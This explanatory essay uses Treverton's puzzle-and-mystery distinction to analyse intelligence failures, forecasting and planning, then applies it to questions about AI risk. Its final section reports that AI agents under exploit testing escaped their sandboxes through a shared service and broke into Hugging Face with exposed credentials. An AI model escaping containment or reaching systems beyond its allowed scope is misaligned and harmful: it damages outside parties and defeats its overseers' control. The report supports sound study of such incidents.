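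The 9/11 Commission described a method of warning that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would reveal each of the most dangerous plans, collect information on those signs, and recommend defences. The commissioners found no evidence that analysts had regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concluded that the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The method is close to what Treverton calls framing a mystery, because analysts use it to identify possible attacks and their signs rather than to predict a date and a target.

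Hindsight affects the example the commissioners chose to show how the method would have worked. They believed that if the Counterterrorist Center had studied aircraft as weapons, it would soon have noticed that terrorists lacked a suicide pilot who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become a warning sign, and the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis would have seemed significant. But the commissioners already knew which method of attack to study. Analysts would also have had to consider truck bombs, ships, poisons, trains and much else. If they had identified four signs for each of 40 methods of attack, the FBI would have been watching for 160 signs. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings.

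That objection weakens the commissioners' example but doesn't refute it. Al-Qaeda had already used suicide bombers in trucks and a boat, so a suicide attack with a plane was a plausible guess. Some precautions the Commission mentioned, such as stronger cockpit doors, would also have helped against ordinary hijackers.

In his review *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004), a former White House adviser on homeland security, instead faults the commissioners for never explaining how different policies could have prevented the attacks. The commissioners may not have been able to explain this. Clarke himself admitted that his advice would not have stopped the plot, even if the new administration had acted on it immediately in 2001.

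| Question in late August 2001 | Did the answer exist? | What officials could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Was Mihdhar in the United States? | Yes | Passed on his name and searched public records |
| Why was Moussaoui learning to fly? | Yes, Moussaoui knew | Sought a warrant for his computer |
| What had bin Laden told his men to do? | Yes, several of them knew | Looked for informants and followed known members |
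| Would the hijackers succeed? | No | Strengthened cockpit doors and searched more passengers |
| How would al-Qaeda attack in later years? | No | Studied possible methods and watched for signs of them |

The commissioners were fair to treat the whereabouts of Mihdhar and the purpose of Moussaoui's lessons as puzzles. They were mostly fair about al-Qaeda's future attacks too, although they made the right scenario look easier to pick out than it was. Accepting Treverton's description of the whole plot as a mystery would have been a worse mistake, because it would have excused the CIA for not passing on a name and visa details it already had.

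### Butler on secrets and mysteries

The second case began with the question of whether Saddam Hussein's Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which sounds like a pure puzzle. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, partly because of intelligence that Iraq had them, and their inspectors later found no stockpiles.

In February 2004 the British government appointed five senior figures under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to find out why. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, says that one "hidden limitation of intelligence" is "its inability to transform a mystery into a secret". An enemy's order of battle, the make-up of its forces, is a secret that intelligence can hope to uncover. The committee put the enemy's intentions in the same class, since they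 "may not be known, but they too are knowable". Its examples of mysteries were what a leader truly believes and how he would react in certain circumstances. Intelligence can inform a judgment about these, but "it cannot import certainty".

Calling intentions knowable and beliefs unknowable is odd, since both are in somebody's head. The committee may have been thinking of the evidence they leave. A general who intends to attack gives orders and moves troops, whereas a ruler can act for years without revealing what he believes. But Saddam's existing beliefs were a puzzle, though perhaps one that no spy could solve, and only his response to future events was a mystery. The committee grouped his beliefs with his future responses because outsiders can only form judgments about either.

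The committee treated the weapons mainly as a puzzle. The government had asked it to compare the intelligence with what inspectors found after the war, so it already had answers to check the intelligence against. But it began with the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that draws up agreed judgments for British ministers. It then asked the agencies for all the reports behind those assessments, including reports they had rejected, and only afterwards compared the assessments with what was now known. This gave it some protection against hindsight, because it could see the misleading evidence.

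The committee also examined intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the network of A. Q. Khan, who had sold nuclear technology from Pakistan. In some of these cases, it said, the agencies had known enough to help persuade governments to abandon secret programmes. Most inquiries after a disaster have no such successes to compare with the failure. The committee reported only on cases whose facts had become public, so its sample was not random, but several cases were still better evidence than one.

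Several of the errors the committee described are mistakes in solving puzzles. Analysts may accept a report that fits their picture and demand more proof of one that doesn't. They may also count the same observation twice. In the committee's example, an informant says a factory is working and a photograph shows trucks moving around it. The photograph seems to confirm the report, but the informant may only have seen the trucks.

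The Arms Control Association reports that, on Iraq itself, the committee criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources and said that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had not checked them properly. Whether a source had seen what he claimed to have seen was a question with an answer, and it was the service's job to look for it. If the agencies had called Iraq's weapons a mystery, they could have excused the failure to check sources by saying that nobody could have known.

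### Silberman-Robb and the American verdict

President George W. Bush appointed a commission to investigate the same failure, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former governor and senator. It had much more time than Butler's committee and reported in March 2005. Its tone was harsher, and it called the American agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons.

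The reasoning behind that phrase was more careful. The commission blamed analysts for not being more candid about how little they knew, rather than for suspecting that Saddam had kept his weapons or failing to discover what very few Iraqis knew. So although the question was a puzzle and the answer was wrong, the commission did not assume that a competent agency would have found the right one.

Both inquiries looked for political pressure. Treverton writes that neither Butler nor the American panel found evidence that leaders had directly told the agencies what to conclude, though some British and American analysts did feel under pressure. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that critics of the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called Butler's report a "whitewash". Aldrich (2005), a historian who reviewed four British inquiries in *Whitehall and the Iraq War*, makes a narrower criticism,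 arguing that the government steered Butler away from asking how intelligence had affected top-level decisions.

Aldrich also describes how the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of members of Parliament, criticised a government dossier in 2003 for not making uncertainty about Iraq's weapons clear. The dossier had referred to Iraq's "continued" production of chemical and biological weapons, but the Joint Intelligence Committee did not know what Iraq had produced or how much. The criticism of the dossier does not depend on hindsight, because it would have been just as sound if soldiers had later found nerve gas.

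### Would it have helped to call the weapons a mystery?

In Smithsonian magazine in 2007, Treverton granted that Iraq's weapons seemed "a quintessential puzzle" but suggested that treating them as a mystery might have worked better. Analysts might then have looked less at technical details and more at Saddam's thinking, including whether he might have feared his neighbours more than the United States and boasted of weapons he did not have in order to deter them. In a 2011 essay on what people should expect of intelligence, however, Treverton called the weapons "another puzzle", alongside the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the hunt for bin Laden.

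The 2011 classification is right, because in 2002 Iraq either had such weapons or did not, and some Iraqis knew which. But the questions Treverton wanted in 2007 were good ones, and analysts could have asked them without calling the problem a mystery. Saddam had obstructed weapons inspectors throughout the 1990s, which could mean that he was hiding weapons or that he was hiding a weakness. Anyone solving a puzzle should compare such explanations. Aldrich says that analysts did not really consider that Iraq might have no such weapons, because they were almost ideologically convinced that all military dictators want them.

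Analysts can also go wrong by reasoning about how a leader thinks. In September 1962, weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, an American estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would not put strategic offensive weapons on the island. Analysts had reasoned about what would be sensible for Moscow to do. Schmitt quotes a CIA colleague's recollection that Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, often said he had a better idea of what was reasonable for the Soviet Union than its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did. Whether there were missiles in Cuba was a puzzle, and photographs from a spy plane solved it.

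The two errors had different origins. Before the Cuban missile crisis, analysts trusted their reading of a leader so much that they expected no missiles. Before the Iraq war, they were also trying not to repeat an earlier mistake. Aldrich notes that they had underestimated Saddam's weapons programme in 1991, and that many of the same specialists were still at work in 2002. The Committee of Privy Counsellors warned in general terms that "memory of past failures can cause over-estimation next time around".

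### Less certain, but not the opposite

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, compared the Butler and Silberman-Robb reports with one by the US Senate in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and later wrote a book on intelligence failure. Treverton, praising the book, quotes Jervis's view that better analysis of Iraq would have made the judgments "less certain" but would not have reached "fundamentally different conclusions". *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, says the real failure was the certainty of the American estimate, which Tenet had called a "slam dunk". Jervis found the agencies' reading of Saddam's behaviour wrong but "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives".

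A calculation with invented numbers shows how he could be right. Suppose Saddam's record alone justified an 80 percent probability that Iraq had the weapons, or odds of 4 to 1. Analysts then receive reports from informants, and they think such reports are five times as likely if Iraq has the weapons as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 20 to 1, and the probability to about 95 percent.

Suppose that the informants turn out to be worthless, so the odds fall back to 4 to 1. The analysts also notice that years of searching have produced no hard evidence. If the chance of finding nothing is 50 percent when Iraq is hiding weapons well and 90 percent when it has none, the odds fall to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 percent. After correcting two serious errors, the analysts still think that Iraq probably has the weapons.

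Thomas Powers, a writer on intelligence, was less forgiving. In an exchange of letters with Jervis in *The New York Review of Books*, he called the evidence that Saddam was seeking nuclear weapons "sparse, fragmentary, thinly supported, inconclusive". Jervis replied to those who blamed political pressure that he would have liked to blame Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney for the failure, but that this would let the agencies off too easily. The two views are closer than they sound. If the evidence was as thin as Powers says, the analysts had little evidence besides Saddam's record, which still pointed to the wrong answer but did not justify calling the case a slam dunk. Powers may have a stronger argument on the nuclear question, where Saddam's record alone might have supported a starting probability much lower than 80 percent.

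Treverton thinks the assessments should have included the strongest argument that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He doubts this would have made "the slightest bit of difference in the rush to war", but ministers and members of Congress would have seen how much of the assessments rested on inference.

### The questions the weapons inquiries left aside

Governments also wanted to know what Saddam might do with his weapons and what would happen to Iraq without him. Those were mysteries, and American analysts seem to have handled them better than the puzzle. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Paul Pillar, who had overseen intelligence analysis on the Middle East, as saying that the agencies thought Saddam unlikely to use such weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless America invaded and tried to overthrow him. That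 is a sensible way to frame a mystery, because the answer depended on what the United States did next. Pillar was defending work he had helped produce, but a review published by the CIA also found that the political and cultural analysis of Iraq after Saddam was right. According to the review, policymakers apparently paid little attention to that analysis, though they had listened to the technical intelligence on weapons, which was wrong.

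The charge of treating mysteries as puzzles therefore fits the governments that went to war better than the inquiries that followed. Treverton recalls that the debate narrowed to whether Saddam had the weapons, neglecting how great a threat he posed, to whom and how soon. Neither government had asked its inquiry into the weapons to examine the aftermath of the invasion. Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, examined it in a later British inquiry, which reported in 2016. Blair told him that nobody could have known what difficulties would follow the invasion. Chilcot answered that hindsight was not required, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the war.

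## Can a mystery be forecast or planned for?

Governments often have to act on a mystery before anyone can know the answer, so they ask analysts for guidance. Treverton thinks analysts can only frame the mystery by identifying the factors that matter and how they might combine. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay use the distinction between puzzles and mysteries in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) to argue against assigning probabilities to mysteries, which they say gives "spurious precision".

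Two Harvard researchers, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, take the opposite view. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), they argue that analysts should describe uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it, and that this means saying how likely each outcome is. Friedman defended the use of probabilities at greater length in a 2019 book, *War and Chance*.

### Kay and King's case against numbers

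In an essay with the same title as the book, Kay builds on Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes thought people could calculate the odds at roulette but had no scientific basis for estimating the probability of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote in 1937. Kay believes such uncertainty is common in business and politics, and that making up numbers does not help anyone manage it.

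The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already given the standard reply. He argued that people who do not choose according to consistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose them money. Suppose an analyst thinks a president has a 60 percent chance of being in office in a year and also a 60 percent chance of being out of it. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he stays, and the same for a ticket worth a dollar if he goes. She would spend $1.20 on the two tickets and win one dollar whether he stays or goes.

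Kay answers that sensible people refuse most bets, partly because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do. This is good advice in a casino, but a government cannot refuse every bet. When President Barack Obama considered raiding the Abbottabad compound in 2011, he could send soldiers and bet that bin Laden was inside, or keep them at home and bet that bin Laden was not there or that a better chance would come.

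Kay's other example is the coronavirus. He and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. That question was certainly too narrow for anyone to answer well, but health ministers did not need to ask it. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in about a century suggests a chance of roughly 4 percent in any year, or about one in three over a decade. The figure is crude, and counting past pandemics differently would change it, but it is still more useful to a minister deciding how many masks to store than the statement that the world "must expect" an epidemic.

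Kay and King also distinguish puzzles from mysteries differently than Treverton does. According to Blueprint's *Revisiting subjective probabilities*, a blog post about the book, they group games of chance with solvable puzzles and most of the real world with unknowable mysteries. The next spin of a roulette wheel is a mystery by Treverton's definition, so Kay and King's distinction is closer to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

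Kay objects to some probabilities for puzzles too. He calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 0.7 probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is or is not. If he is right, his objection to such probabilities does not depend on the future being open.

### The odds on bin Laden

The decision to raid the compound, which Kay and King discuss repeatedly, also depended on a puzzle, which was whether bin Laden was there. At a meeting in March 2011, Obama's advisers gave him very different estimates of the probability. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) repeats a journalist's account in which the leader of the CIA team said 95 percent and Michael Morell, a senior official at the agency, said 60. Most people said about 80, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty",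 in an interview quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty*. In *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, a hostile review for UnHerd, Chivers (2020) says that Kay and King praise Obama for simply making a decision instead of combining the figures.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one number. Suppose Obama had been given two estimates of the chance that bin Laden was at home, one of 95 percent and one of 35 percent, and found them equally believable. In 100 such cases, the first estimate would be right in about 50, and bin Laden would be at home in 47.5 of those. He would be at home in 17.5 of the other 50, which makes 65 in all. If a president has to decide that day and would order the raid on a firm estimate of 65 percent, he should therefore order it on this divided advice too.

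The range around an estimate matters more when a leader can wait before deciding. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that likelihood. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, because hardly anything she could learn would change the figure. She might also estimate a 50 percent chance that a dictator will fall, but if she has only a few scraps of information, one good report could move her estimate to 20 or 80 percent. A leader who hears "50 percent, but low confidence" knows that it may be worth waiting for that report.

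American analysts have not always distinguished likelihood from confidence. A 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme carefully defined both terms in its opening pages, but Friedman and Zeckhauser found that its main judgments then used "confidence" 19 times to express probability.

Obama could use the figures without averaging them on paper. If all his advisers had said 3 percent, he would presumably not have sent the soldiers.

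### Words instead of numbers

Analysts who avoid numbers still have to describe likelihood in words, which readers may misunderstand. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30 percent. *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

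Such vagueness was normal in National Intelligence Estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 gave any likelihood as a number, even counting phrases such as "close to even", and 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining any alternative.

Friedman and colleagues rounded each of 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to the nearest of the few categories that intelligence agencies express in words, such as "likely". The forecasts became less accurate, so the finer differences between the numbers had contained real information. This result counts against one claim made by defenders of vague wording, that numbers add arbitrary detail. These defenders also say that numbers give guesses a false air of rigour and encourage overconfidence.

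Vague wording also makes it hard to measure how accurate the agencies' forecasts are. One study compared the agencies' written reports with an internal prediction market, where American intelligence officers bet on events. Because the reports rarely gave probabilities, readers had to guess the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on the study, objects that these guesses closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's, so the study may have underrated the reports.

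### What the forecasting records show

A method for scoring forecasts needs to reward honesty, but Friedman and Zeckhauser show that a "batting average", the share of predictions that come true, rewards analysts for hiding their doubts. An analyst in early 2012 might have thought that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had a 60 percent chance of lasting the year. If she flatly predicted that he would stay, she could expect to score 0.6. If she instead reported a 60 percent chance that he would stay and a 40 percent chance that he would not, and scored whichever fraction she had given to the true outcome, she could expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52.

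The Brier score corrects this. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the analyst believes an event is 60 percent likely, reporting 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 100 percent gives 0.40.

The best-known early study is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, many of them for events several years ahead. The experts forecast better than undergraduates, but they were overconfident, and experience did not help them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the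 variance in outcomes, and that statistical models did much better. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

Forecasters did better in the tournaments that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, where nearly all the questions concerned events between a month and a year away. In the first two years, 743 people recruited by a University of Pennsylvania group made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Those who did well early generally kept doing well, which would be unlikely if the events had been unpredictable and success had been luck. Teams did about 10 percent better than people working alone, and training in probability also helped, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. However, the forecasters were volunteers of above-average intelligence,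 and they could revise their answers until each question closed.

Mandel and Barnes studied a rarer kind of evidence, forecasts that analysts had made in their ordinary work. From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa gave numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports. The events were due within about a year, and many within six months. In 94 percent of the 1,514 forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes.

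The analysts were also too cautious. When they gave an event a 75 percent chance, the best correction was to raise it to about 90 percent. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their conclusions to sceptical managers learn not to overstate them. They warn other agencies to study their own records before applying the same correction.

The researchers had to leave out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because the wording was too loose to tell whether the event had happened. They also left out forecasts in which analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" instead of numbers. Treating the second group as fifty-fifty guesses raised the average Brier score only to 0.097.

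By Treverton's definition, nearly all the questions in these studies were mysteries, because the events had not happened yet. Nye's question about whether Yeltsin would still be in power in a year would have fitted easily into the American tournament. So people can forecast at least some mysteries, but some are easy to forecast. One Canadian forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and few countries make that decision in any given six months. If a list contained only near-certainties and near-impossibilities, any sensible person's forecasts could explain most of the variance in outcomes.

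Tetlock's experts faced longer deadlines and did not choose the questions, so the gap between 76 percent and 20 percent does not show that the Canadians were almost four times as good. Still, easy questions probably don't explain the whole gap. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, then measured how well the analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that would not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the analysts scored 0.966 on the easier forecasts and 0.913 on the harder ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined a further set of reports and again found that the analysts were well calibrated but too cautious. They did as well on the key judgments at the front of a report as elsewhere.

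Forecasters can also have a good average and still fail on the occasions that matter most. When Treverton ran the process that produced America's intelligence estimates, someone told him that you can beat any weather forecaster by predicting that today's weather will continue. That rule is right on most days but fails whenever the weather changes. The Canadian study covers the Arab uprisings of 2011, but its averages do not show how well the analysts forecast them. Treverton suspects that American specialists on Egypt would have said no if asked whether events in Tunisia might affect the country.

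Language models now attempt the same kind of question. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which continually compares models with people. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of GPT-4.5, the best model. The institute calculated that models would catch up in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching people on such questions would not show that a model can forecast five years ahead, because nobody can score a five-year forecast until the five years have passed.

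### How to frame a mystery

Framing is most useful where forecasting records are limited, because it prepares a government for several outcomes. It can also include probabilities. In Smithsonian magazine, Treverton compares it to the way doctors revise a rough probability of disease as test results come in, and he calls this "Bayesian mystery framing". He and Friedman therefore disagree less than his slogan about mysteries suggests.

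Treverton's main example of a mystery is the end of the Soviet Union. He writes that without Gorbachev the country might still be "doddering along today", so he faults American intelligence for neglecting internal Soviet weaknesses rather than for failing to predict when the country would end.

Many signs of Soviet weakness were visible. Émigrés described toasters that were as likely to catch fire as to brown the bread, and in the mid-1970s the demographer Murray Feshbach brought back figures showing that male life expectancy was falling. Officials said that the defence industry was different and that Russians were dying earlier because they drank too much. In 1977 the columnist Bernard Levin put together a story in which change would come from loyal Soviet officials who had privately admitted the truth about their country. For convenience, he set the date at 14 July 1989. Many other columnists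 must have guessed wrong about the Soviet Union, so his success proves little about his foresight. But analysts who had his story in mind would have seen why Feshbach's figures mattered.

American intelligence did not properly frame the Soviet crisis until November 1990, in *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*. The text is in the CIA's declassified collection *At Cold War's End*.

The first step is to name the factors the outcome depends on. In the estimate, the two main factors were how fast the economy declined and how well Gorbachev got on with Yeltsin, who by then led the Russian republic.

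The second is to say how the factors affect each other. A steep economic decline would make a new agreement between Moscow and the republics almost impossible and unrest more likely. The more openly the two men fought, the more unstable the country would become. They were already fighting over a plan for economic reform, so the economic problems and their conflict were making each other worse.

The third is to write down distinct outcomes, and the fourth is to list the early signs of each. The estimate gave four scenarios for the next year and the conditions that could lead to them. The first three columns of the table summarise the estimate, while the signs in the last column are illustrations.

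| Scenario | Rough probability | What could lead to it | Possible early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration short of anarchy | Close to even | No effective market reform and no agreement with the republics | Missed reform deadlines; more republics ignoring Soviet laws |
| Anarchy | 1 in 5 or less | Economic collapse, uncontrollable strikes, or the assassination of Gorbachev or Yeltsin | Food trains failing to arrive; police refusing orders |
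| Military intervention | 1 in 5 or less, and much lower for a coup | Breakdown of transport, attacks on central institutions, or anarchy | Unusual troop movements near Moscow |
| "Light at the end of the tunnel" | 1 in 5 or less | Progress on markets, new parties and relations with the republics | A treaty that the main republics agree to sign |

The estimate also described what each scenario would mean for the United States. Anarchy, for example, could bring refugees, civil wars and doubt about who controlled the nuclear weapons. Policymakers could therefore weigh each outcome's likelihood against its consequences, which is why Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend the document as a model. They found only one other estimate among the 379, on Russia in 1992, that gave numbers for three or more outcomes.

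The estimate had faults as a forecast. Its scenarios overlapped, since anarchy might itself bring in the army, so nobody could add up their probabilities or score them unambiguously. In August 1991 hardliners attempted a coup, which the analysts had thought the least likely form of military intervention. It failed within days, and by the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed. The analysts had thought Gorbachev would probably still be president after a year, and in November 1991 he was. But in their most likely scenario the system did not disintegrate entirely, and none of the four scenarios described a failed coup followed by a largely peaceful break-up.

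The estimate did better as a guide to what to watch, because it covered a possible coup, the republics and Yeltsin's rivalry with Gorbachev. The previous estimate, from November 1989, had focused on Gorbachev continuing his reforms and treated a crackdown as less likely. Most analysts then thought there was a decent chance that concessions and warnings would blunt the Baltic republics' demands to leave, but Lithuania declared independence four months later.

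Analysts can also revise a frame as new evidence arrives. In *The CIA Vindicated*, Berkowitz and Richelson argue that the agency did predict the Soviet collapse. They quote a May 1991 paper that forecast a major shift of power to the republics within a year, unless a traditionalist coup had blocked it. This was an excellent warning three months before the coup, but a government that wanted to rethink its whole defence policy would have needed it years earlier.

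### When a decision does not need the answer

People can disagree about the probability of a mystery and still agree on what to do. Suppose a country buys most of its gas through a pipeline that crosses a neighbour, and the neighbour may fall into civil war next year. If the pipeline closes, the country will lose $1,000 million. A supplier offers to reserve enough gas on ships to prevent the whole loss, for $10 million.

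Like a precaution against an attack, the fee is worth paying on average if the risk is above a threshold:

probability of closure > cost of protection ÷ loss prevented

Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. One adviser thinks the risk of closure is 2 percent, which makes the expected loss $20 million. Another thinks it is 10 percent, which makes it $100 million. Both should recommend paying the $10 million. A spy might settle part of their disagreement about the neighbour's politics, but no estimate between 2 and 10 percent would change the decision.

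The calculation depends on how well the protection works. If the ships could replace only half the gas and so prevent half the loss, the threshold would double to 2 percent, and the more optimistic adviser would see no clear reason to pay. A government may therefore learn more by checking the supplier's promises, which is a puzzle, than by debating the chance of war.

The threshold also shows when a word such as "remote" is too vague. Cold War estimates repeatedly called a Soviet attack unlikely, and hardly anyone disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a risk of 1 percent a year would have justified very different policies from a risk of 0.01 percent. If the threshold for some defence was 0.1 percent, a president could not tell from the word "unlikely" whether to pay for it.

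### When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold

Suppose the supplier withdraws the offer, and the only complete protection is to build storage tanks for $50 million. The threshold rises to 5 percent, so the adviser who says 2 percent opposes building and the one who says 10 percent supports it. The government could ask for more information, but that may not settle the disagreement, because the war may depend on decisions that the neighbour's politicians have not yet made.

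Robust planning means seeking a choice that works tolerably well across the whole range of estimates, even if it is not the best for any single one. Suppose engineers can refit some old tanks for $15 million, which would prevent half the loss. The table gives the average total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including any losses from a closure.

| Choice | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 6% | If the risk is 10% |
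|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Refit the old tanks | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Build full storage | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the government does nothing and the risk is really 10 percent, it pays $50 million more on average than it needed to. If it builds full storage and the risk is really 2 percent, it pays $30 million more. If it refits the old tanks, it pays at most $15 million more on average, whether the risk is 2 or 10 percent. A planner who refuses to choose between the advisers would therefore refit the tanks. A planner who averages their figures would do the same, because refitting is also the cheapest choice at a risk of 6 percent.

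The two planners would not always agree. If a careful study put the risk firmly at 2 percent, doing nothing would be cheapest, and refitting the tanks would cost slightly more than the protection was worth. Planning for the whole range makes most sense when nobody has good reason to think one end of it is more likely.

The government can also put off part of the decision. It could refit the old tanks now, buy the land for the new ones, and start building if it sees the early signs of civil war that its analysts have listed. This works only if the signs appear before it is too late to build. Framing the mystery is useful even if the analysts cannot agree on a single probability, because the government needs to know what to watch for and how much notice it will get.

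Kay recommends a similar approach for businesses and governments. He wants plans that are robust and resilient, with spare capacity and parts that can fail without bringing down the whole. He says that before the 2008 financial crisis, people saw such precautions as inefficient, and banks returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders. Chivers agrees that people should expect surprises and never bet more than they can afford to lose, but he sees no reason to give up probabilities as well.

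Spare capacity, unlike a list of scenarios, can help when a shortage has a cause that no analyst thought of. Stored gas helps whether the pipeline closes because of a civil war, an earthquake or a quarrel over prices. It would not help in a shortage of grain or medicines, though, so a government that cannot afford to store everything still has to judge which shortages are more likely.

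## Which questions about AI risk can be settled by finding a fact?

Several questions about AI risk, the harm that AI systems might do through misuse, accident or loss of human control, already have answers. A government can check whether its question is one of them before it pays for spare capacity or argues about probabilities.

Writers on AI have mostly used the distinction between puzzles and mysteries for purposes other than sorting AI's risks. *Puzzles and Mysteries in Generative AI* (2025) applies it to the problems that language models can help people solve. Mind Matters' *AI’s Not “The Answer” In Our World of Mysteries, Not Puzzles* (2025) warns that a focus on AI encourages people to treat mysteries as puzzles. The classifications below therefore apply Treverton's definition directly, and other people might classify some of the questions differently.

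### Chips, data centres and company secrets

Companies train the largest AI models in data centres full of specialised chips, so a government that wants to know what a rival could train may ask how many chips the rival has in one place. The data centre's operator can look up the number in an inventory. Outsiders such as Epoch AI, a research institute, have to estimate it from satellite pictures and public documents, much as analysts once counted Soviet missile silos from above. An inspector with access to the building could correct a bad estimate.

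It is harder to find out how many advanced chips have reached China despite American export controls. Manufacturers know what they sold and each smuggler knows his own shipments, but perhaps nobody knows the total. The total is still a puzzle, like the amount of oil in an undrilled field, because the chips are in particular buildings and somebody could count them. The question needs careful wording, because Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries.

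Whether a model can complete a given task today is easier to settle, because a tester can give it the task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models this way with simulated cyberattacks. If a model succeeds once without cheating, it can do the task under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that has failed ten times may succeed with clearer instructions or more time.

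Sometimes the only people with the evidence have reasons to keep it private. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than they should need to.

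METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. No document at Anthropic contains the true percentage. Finding it would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers had no help from AI, and no such company exists. Employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

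### What the records of the Hugging Face attack settled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can act through software over many steps, for example by running programs. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and was relying on sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents found flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared and got online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems by using exposed login credentials and exploiting further flaws.

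For several days, nobody knew whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but it could not say which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The answer was in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI had not found it yet. In its *Incident Technical Report*, published that August, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

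Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about one of the company's tests. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the answer, and they solved the puzzle by comparing their evidence.

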